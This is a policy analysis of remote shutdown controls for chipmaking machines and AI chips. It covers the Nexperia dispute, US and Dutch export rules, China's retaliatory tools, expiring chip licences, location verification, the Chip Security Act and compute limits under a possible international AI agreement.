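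Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said the two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). But each half has been becoming less dependent on the other. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. An executive of the Chinese unit claimed that it reached mass production on 300-millimetre wafers less than 11 months after losing its European wafers, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. The claim is self-serving, but Yicai also reports that the unit has gradually rebuilt its supply chain.

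Karremans had argued that Europe was safer when it and China needed each other's factories. If he is right that European production would have vanished without the order, the order did some good. But the dispute that followed has weakened the mutual dependence he wanted to preserve. It has also hurt Wingtech, whose revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026.

Dutch ministers could enforce an order at ASML more easily, because its management and much of its technical staff are in the Netherlands. But Karremans only ordered Nexperia to leave its own assets as they were, and China retaliated four days later. An order to disable a customer's machines would go much further. Much of the harm from China's retaliation fell on carmakers that had no part in the dispute, and they would have reason to lobby against a repeat.

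### The American claim over foreign toolmakers

The United States claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make and sell abroad. A foreign product bound for China normally comes under American export rules if more than 25% of its value is controlled American content, though the threshold is zero for some lithography machines. The foreign direct product rule also covers foreign goods made with certain American technology or software. The MATCH Act would apply both rules much more widely.

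ASML is vulnerable to US pressure because it makes light sources for its machines in San Diego. If it defied the US government, it could face penalties and lose access to parts it can't replace quickly.

Like the Dutch rules, these are prohibitions. Washington can forbid a delivery or a repair, but no published American rule requires a foreign company to disable a machine it has already sold. The US government has more direct authority over PDF Solutions, the California company that owns the network between ASML and its customers' machines. Cutting that network would probably leave the machines running but remove the means of stopping them remotely.

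The Dutch government objects to the American claim on principle. Sjoerdsma told parliament in May and June 2026 that every country is responsible for its own export law, and that the Netherlands follows the EU's dual-use rules, under which officials judge each application separately and apply the same rules to every country. In November he said more bluntly that the United States is not the boss of Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters, according to 虎嗅网. He also complained that Washington wanted allies to restrict chipmaking machines while it sold powerful AI chips to China itself. The government hoped to stop the bill with help from the European Commission, Germany and France. It was also considering bilateral and European countermeasures if the bill passed, but did not specify any.

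One existing European tool is the EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. It applies only to the laws on its list, so the EU would have to add the MATCH Act. ASML would then have to break either European or American law.

The Dutch government would find it hard to justify ordering the shutdown of a machine in Taiwan without Taiwan's agreement, because a Dutch minister has told Washington that every country makes its own rules.

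In September 2025 the United States extended its trade restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by a blacklisted firm. The rule threatened Nexperia, whose Chinese owner was blacklisted. According to Taylor Wessing, Nexperia had promised the Dutch state that it would change how it was run because of the rule, but had failed to do so. Dutch ministers made their own decision to intervene, but they made it amid American pressure.

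### China's means of reply

China can choose from several legal instruments, some of which it has already used on other companies.

| Instrument | What it allows | Likely use after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on one company | Requiring licences for goods from its Chinese sites | Cutting supplies to European industry, as with Nexperia |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Freezing assets, refusing visas and banning business with people or companies that help carry out discriminatory foreign measures | Sanctions on ASML or Dutch officials, and lawsuits by Chinese fabs |
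| Decree against foreign extraterritorial measures | Countermeasures and a list of foreign organisations and people that help enforce such measures | Punishing ASML for obeying an American rule |
| Unreliable entity list (2020) | Barring a company from trade with China and investment there | Shutting ASML out of the market |
| Rare-earth controls | Refusing or delaying exports of metals and magnets | Slowing production at ASML and its suppliers |
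| Cybersecurity review | Barring operators of critical infrastructure from buying a product | Excluding foreign machines with remote access |
| Orders to buy domestic tools | Reserving part of a new fab for Chinese machines | Permanently reducing ASML's sales |

Sjoerdsma told parliament in June about the decree against extraterritorial measures and warned that China's countermeasures could reach beyond its borders. The decree applies more clearly to the MATCH Act than to a Dutch order, because a Dutch company that obeys Dutch law isn't enforcing another country's rules. China could still call the Dutch order extraterritorial because the machine is in China.

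Like the American rules, China's rare-earth rules of October 2025 claimed authority over some foreign products, including those containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. They also provided for case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and the machines that make them. Beijing suspended the rules for a year in November as part of a truce with Washington. Lithography machines contain strong magnets, which often need rare earths, so a long interruption in supply would affect ASML once its stocks ran out.

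In 2023 a cybersecurity review led China to bar operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron. The cyberspace regulator has since questioned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its chips. A shutdown of a Chinese fab would give the regulator far better grounds for action than it had in either case. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic companies.

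Excluding ASML entirely would be the most obvious punishment, and Het Financieele Dagblad reported in September 2024 that Beijing had threatened it. The minister refused to confirm or deny this (Klever 2024, *Vragen van de leden Hirsch en Thijssen*). China accounted for 23% of ASML's €8.4 billion in machine sales in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate ASML would lose nearly €2 billion a quarter, plus service revenue. But Chinese fabs still need ASML's machines and engineers, so excluding the company would have much of the effect on China that the MATCH Act is meant to have. China would lose much less by putting pressure on other European companies. The controls on Nexperia's exports worked that way, and they helped get the Dutch order suspended within seven weeks.

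### A shutdown in wartime and in peacetime

In peacetime, a shutdown of the immersion machines in China would have almost no legal justification. ASML sold them lawfully, some under Dutch export licences, and their owners would not consent. The company would face damages claims and criminal charges in China, and China could use every instrument in the table while normal trade continued. A government that wanted to slow China's chip production could instead refuse licences for parts and updates, which would be much safer legally.

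A shutdown in Taiwan during an invasion would be easier to justify. Taiwan's government has the clearest claim to order one, because TSMC and its fabs are under its jurisdiction. If the government told TSMC to stop the machines and TSMC asked ASML for help, TSMC's consent as the owner would largely resolve the contract, property and computer-crime problems. It is less certain whether Taiwan's emergency laws would let the government give that order if TSMC objected.

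China's threats would also carry less weight in a war that brought broad sanctions, because ASML would already have lost most of its Chinese business and a shutdown would add little to that loss. In a blockade or a limited attack, China's trade with Europe might continue, and the Dutch government would then have as much to lose as in peacetime.

A shutdown would be hard to authorize just before an invasion, when a stop command could still get through but Taiwan is formally at peace. Dutch emergency powers offer no clear basis for an order at that stage, and Taiwan's government might not yet be ready to give one. ASML would then have firm legal ground to stop the machines only if TSMC had already agreed in writing to when ASML may do so and who can authorize it.

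## Proposals to shut down AI chips remotely

A maker can most easily get customers to agree to remote shutdown before they buy the product. Some researchers want to take this approach with AI chips, the processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes Nvidia's best ones with ASML's EUV machines. Under the proposals, each chip would have a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature in the chip or its firmware (the basic software that controls it) that reports on, limits or stops the chip's use under set rules.

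The immediate aim is to enforce American export controls, which bar China from buying the best chips. Some researchers also hope governments could use such mechanisms to enforce an international limit on AI development.

### How an expiring licence would work

The proposal closest to a kill switch is an expiring licence, which depends on digital signatures. A licensing authority, which could be the chipmaker or a government agency, has a secret key for signing renewals. The chip has a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. The licence then works in five steps:

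1. The chipmaker stores the public key permanently in the chip and gives the chip a first allowance of running time or calculations.
2. The chip subtracts from the allowance as it works.
3. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a new random number and puts it in a request for renewal.
4. The authority decides whether the owner is still entitled to use the chip. If so, it signs a renewal containing the same random number, so nobody can use the renewal twice.
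5. The chip checks the signature and the number, then tops up its allowance. If no valid renewal arrives, it stops or slows down when the allowance reaches zero.

The owner can carry the request and the renewal on a storage device, so the chip never has to go online.

One design, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads the licence check across the whole chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), each of the design's small security blocks checks the licence independently and controls circuitry that the chip needs. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100 chip.

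A licence that expires after a set time needs a clock inside the chip that keeps running when the power is off. No clock is needed if the licence expires after a set number of calculations, but its expiry date then depends on how heavily the chip is used. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second, so an allowance for 30 days at full speed would be about 2.6 × 10^21 calculations, which would last 60 days at half speed.

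Counting calculations could also help governments notice large training runs. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. A run of that size would use up about 3,900 of these monthly allowances. But the authority would need to know which chips were working together, because thousands of unrelated customers could use up as many allowances.

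### Location checks, attestation and stop commands

People often call several other mechanisms kill switches too, though most of them can't stop a chip.

| Mechanism | What the chip does | If the owner disconnects it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | Stops or slows without a signed renewal | Runs until the allowance is used up, unless someone brings a renewal |
| Location verification | Answers a signal so that others can estimate where it is | Keeps running, but its location is unknown |
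| Remote attestation | Signs a statement of what firmware or software it is running | Keeps running, but can't prove what it is doing |
| Stop command | Obeys an instruction to stop | Keeps running |

Location verification can use the time a chip takes to answer a signal from a server whose position is known. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away. Through optical fibre, where light is slower, the limit is about 100 kilometres. The Georgetown think tank CSET says such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which building it is in.

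Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, but it gave no start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 chips and can also verify their integrity cryptographically, which is probably a form of attestation.

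Nvidia presents the tool as a way to monitor and verify chips, and does not claim that it can disable them. In that respect it resembles ASML's monitoring of its EUV machines. A licensing authority could refuse to renew a chip's licence until the chip passed a location check. A smuggled chip would then stop working, whereas a location check alone would only reveal that it was missing or in the wrong place.

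### How close the technology is

The current debate took shape in early 2024, when two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and RAND, published studies of how to build such controls into chips. Researchers have since suggested three main ways to do the counting, which Ansari compares.

According to RAND's study, the H100 already counts its own calculations and data transfers, and engineers could add logic that caps these counts under a licence. This would be the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined opponent, because Nvidia designed the counters to find faults. Petrie's scattered blocks have the advantage of redundancy. A third design, FlexHEG, puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors everything going in and out. Nobody has published an estimate of how much that would slow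 the chip down.

Ansari suggests using the existing counters where chip owners cooperate, as under domestic regulation, and an enclosed processor where governments need more assurance. On Ansari's four-point scale, on-chip counting "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. An earlier assessment by Peter Barnett and colleagues similarly rated on-chip mechanisms as having "low technological readiness".

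In a report for the Center for a New American Security, Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the feature, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. If work began in January 2027, licences would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. The estimate assumes that the companies try to develop the feature, and even then the wait is long for a field that changes so quickly.

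Ansari argues that governments should demand tamper-evident chips, because it is unrealistic to demand chips that nobody can ever tamper with. Tamper-evident hardware shows inspectors that somebody has interfered with it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals do at nuclear sites. This standard makes sense for an agreement that includes inspections, but it helps much less with export controls, since inspectors won't visit a smuggled chip in a secret data centre.

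### The Chip Security Act

Congress has concentrated on locating AI chips rather than disabling them. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate version gave companies 180 days to add location verification to exported chips, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It also included a later phase of stronger "secondary protections". A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said the bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches, which it allowed but did not require.

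The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version on 26 March 2026. The vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the commerce department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted. It can be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site also count, so a company might comply without changing its chips. The text does not require a chip that fails the check to stop working.

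Rehman, a blogger who stresses having no legal experience, argues that a year is too long and that "periodic" inspections should be random. The second point is sensible, though the commerce department could still insist on surprise visits.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, but his account fits Nvidia's announcement two weeks later of the location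 requirement for neoclouds.

By July 2026 senators expected to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Beijing denounced all three measures, as Chow reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Faisal writes that Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach the bills, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing the same day that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. For the Chip Security Act to become law, Congress still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it.

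### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip

American talk of tracking chips caused problems for Nvidia in China long before Congress voted on the idea. The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with export controls. In July 2025, after the US government had lifted a restriction on selling it, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access. The regulator was concerned about "tracking and positioning", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Windows Central reports that the concern came at least partly from American officials' comments about adding trackers to exported chips.

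Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in a blog post in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He mainly argues that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The factual claim is easier to accept than the recommendation.

Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 contains a backdoor, and Nvidia has clearly and publicly denied that it does. Nvidia would know, and would lose customers around the world if someone proved the denial false. But it also wanted to sell the H20 in China, which gave it a strong reason to deny the accusation, and outsiders cannot easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no backdoor. ASML, by contrast, declined to comment on the 2024 report about its machines.

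The post was also aimed at Washington, where Congress was considering the Chip Security Act. Nvidia opposed a feature that some American politicians wanted while trying to convince Beijing that its chips didn't already have it. The dispute suggests that merely proposing such a feature can damage trust, even in chips that customers already own.

### Would a licence make chips less secure?

Nvidia argues that kill switches create a single point of failure. Good security has several layers, so that no one flaw can bring down a whole system. A built-in switch would be a flaw that the owner can't remove, and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

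Nvidia also cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted messages but let the government recover the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that the existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law raises the same objection to location verification. It warns that the required features could make the chips less secure and harm allied countries that depend on American technology.

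An expiring licence could also do damage without any hacker. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips with 30-day licences that fall due evenly over the month, and renews each licence on its last day. If the licensing authority's computers failed for three days, 10,000 chips would stop. The company could avoid this by renewing a week early, but a failure of more than a week would still stop some chips. Nvidia points out that its chips are also in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, where a sudden stop could be dangerous. A licence could exempt such uses or slow the chip down gradually.

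Supporters reply that these controls don't need to give anyone access to a customer's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the Chip Security Act, argues that signal-based location checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. It adds that American officials currently have to choose between blocking exports, which helps Chinese chipmakers, and approving them despite the smuggling. The group says officials could safely allow more exports if they could verify where chips were.

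An offline licence is also quite different from the Clipper chip. The AI chip sends out a short request and accepts a short signed answer, and neither has to reveal anything about the customer's work. In its post, Nvidia rejects the idea of a "good" secret backdoor, but a licence would be public, and independent researchers could test the design before anyone had to use it. A chip that accepts only firmware signed by its maker already depends on the maker keeping a key secret.

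These are good answers to the fear of spying, but only partial answers to the fear of being cut off. However well engineers design it, a licence exists to give somebody the power to stop a customer's chips. Foreign governments would have to trust both the authority's computer security and its future politics. Location verification raises this problem much less, because the chip keeps running whatever the result. That may be why Congress made more progress with it than with licences.

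Nvidia contrasts kill switches with optional software that customers use with their "knowledge and consent". The new rule for neoclouds makes this distinction less clear, because the companies will know about Fleet Intelligence but can refuse it only by not doing business with the dominant seller of AI chips. A similar rule requiring an expiring licence would be disclosed just as openly but would restrict customers far more.

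### Chips compared with chipmaking machines

An AI chip needs almost no maintenance from its maker. Once installed in a data centre, it can run for years, and a company that loses Nvidia's support can keep using the software it has. Withdrawing support is the best-documented way to put pressure on a fab, but it would have little effect on a data centre. This is the main reason why people who want to control chips after their sale are so interested in expiring licences. ASML has little need for such licences, because an EUV machine will eventually break down without ASML's parts.

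Chips also far outnumber EUV machines. Fleet Intelligence alone monitors more than 300 chips for each of the 314 EUV machines in operation, and the industry sells millions of chips a year. A person could review each licence for a few hundred machines and telephone the owner if something looked wrong, but chips would need an automatic system. If a monthly check wrongly rejected one item in a thousand, a million chips would produce 1,000 false alarms a month, while the EUV machines would produce about one every three months.

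A false alarm would do much more harm in a fab than in a data centre. Operators of large data centres expect some chips to fail, and they move the work to other chips, but a stopped EUV machine can delay thousands of wafers. An expiring licence is therefore more tolerable on a chip than on a chipmaking machine, provided that the chips' licences don't all expire at once.

ASML sells its EUV machines to a handful of customers, whereas Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies before anyone uses them. In the case against Super Micro's co-founder, for example, the chipmaker may have done nothing wrong and still not know where its product went. In November 2026 the US commerce department began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal.

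The chips are also easy to smuggle, since a person can carry one in a suitcase. A licence tied to a location check would therefore be far more useful for chips than for EUV machines, just as a relocation lock is more useful on a lathe than on one of those machines.

Large AI data centres are harder to hide than single chips. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few of them hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of just a few chips can run it afterwards. Inspectors could therefore watch the main training sites without tracking every chip. If a dangerous model already existed, they would have to watch small clusters too, and licences in the chips might then restrict clusters that inspectors couldn't reach.

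Stopping a fab affects the total amount of computing power only after a delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 100 units of AI computing power and adds 8 a month. If every chip had a 30-day licence and the authority stopped renewing them, all existing chips would be idle within a month. If every leading fab stopped instead, chips already in production or on their way to customers might keep arriving for four months, raising the total to 132 units, where it would stay until chips began to wear out. After a year, that would be about a third less than the 196 units the world would otherwise have had, but about a third more than it had when the fabs closed.

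The remaining chips would also become more useful as AI research advanced. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, the 132 units could do as much after a year as 396 could at the start.

Licences would also take time to work, because engineers can't add new circuitry to chips that customers already have. In the same example, if all new chips had a licence from the first day, an authority could stop 96 of the 196 units after a year, but not the 100 older ones.

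### Fabs in an international AI agreement

Some researchers think governments may one day want to slow or halt the development of more powerful AI systems. Chip production is an attractive place to start because a few fabs make virtually all high-end AI chips and depend on even fewer suppliers. Barnett concludes that tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold.

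Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. The plan in *The Closing Window* would ban training runs above a set size. Governments would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production to ensure that new chips went only to those sites. They would also restrict research that made the limits easier to exceed. People could keep using existing AI systems.

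Fabs would stay open under this plan. Governments would need inspectors and records to track how many chips each fab made and where the chips went, but they would not need a way to stop the machines.

Barnett and colleagues' earlier work considered closing fabs altogether, with other countries monitoring their electricity use to confirm that they had stopped. A working fab uses so much power that a shutdown would be hard to fake. Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine a register of chips with offline licences and limits that halt a chip after a set number of calculations. Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, alongside an international AI agency.

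As Ansari and Barnett describe them, none of these plans relies on disabling chipmaking machines remotely. The pause button would stop the chips instead, and it requires on-chip counting, which still has no working prototype.

A good reason to leave remote disablement out is that a government that has agreed to close a fab can tell the operator to switch the machines off, so no one in the Netherlands needs to send a command. Rival governments would mainly want proof that the fab had stopped and would not secretly restart. Inspectors and electricity meters could give them that, but ASML's word that it had sent a command would not. Under Barnett's last resort for chips, countries would likewise switch them off or disconnect them, and inspectors from rival states would check.

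Remote disablement could matter more if a country broke the agreement. If ASML could stop that country's machines, the other members would have a quick response short of sanctions or force. But that country's government would control the fab and could disconnect it before breaking the agreement, so a stop command would probably fail. A licence that expires unless renewed would be more reliable, and the members could share control of renewals so that no single government could stop a rival's fabs. This would require new software or hardware in the machines, and China would have to accept it on machines it already owns.

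A simpler penalty would be to stop repairing machines and supplying parts for any fab that left the agreement. Members largely have the powers to do this already, and EUV machines would be especially vulnerable. But the penalty would take months to have its full effect, and in that time the machines would keep making chips, adding to a stock that needs no maintenance.

This approach depends on chip production remaining concentrated. If China develops good EUV machines of its own, ASML's cooperation will no longer be enough to control who can make the best chips. Ansari warns that production may stay concentrated for only about as long as engineers need to develop licences and other controls for the chips themselves.
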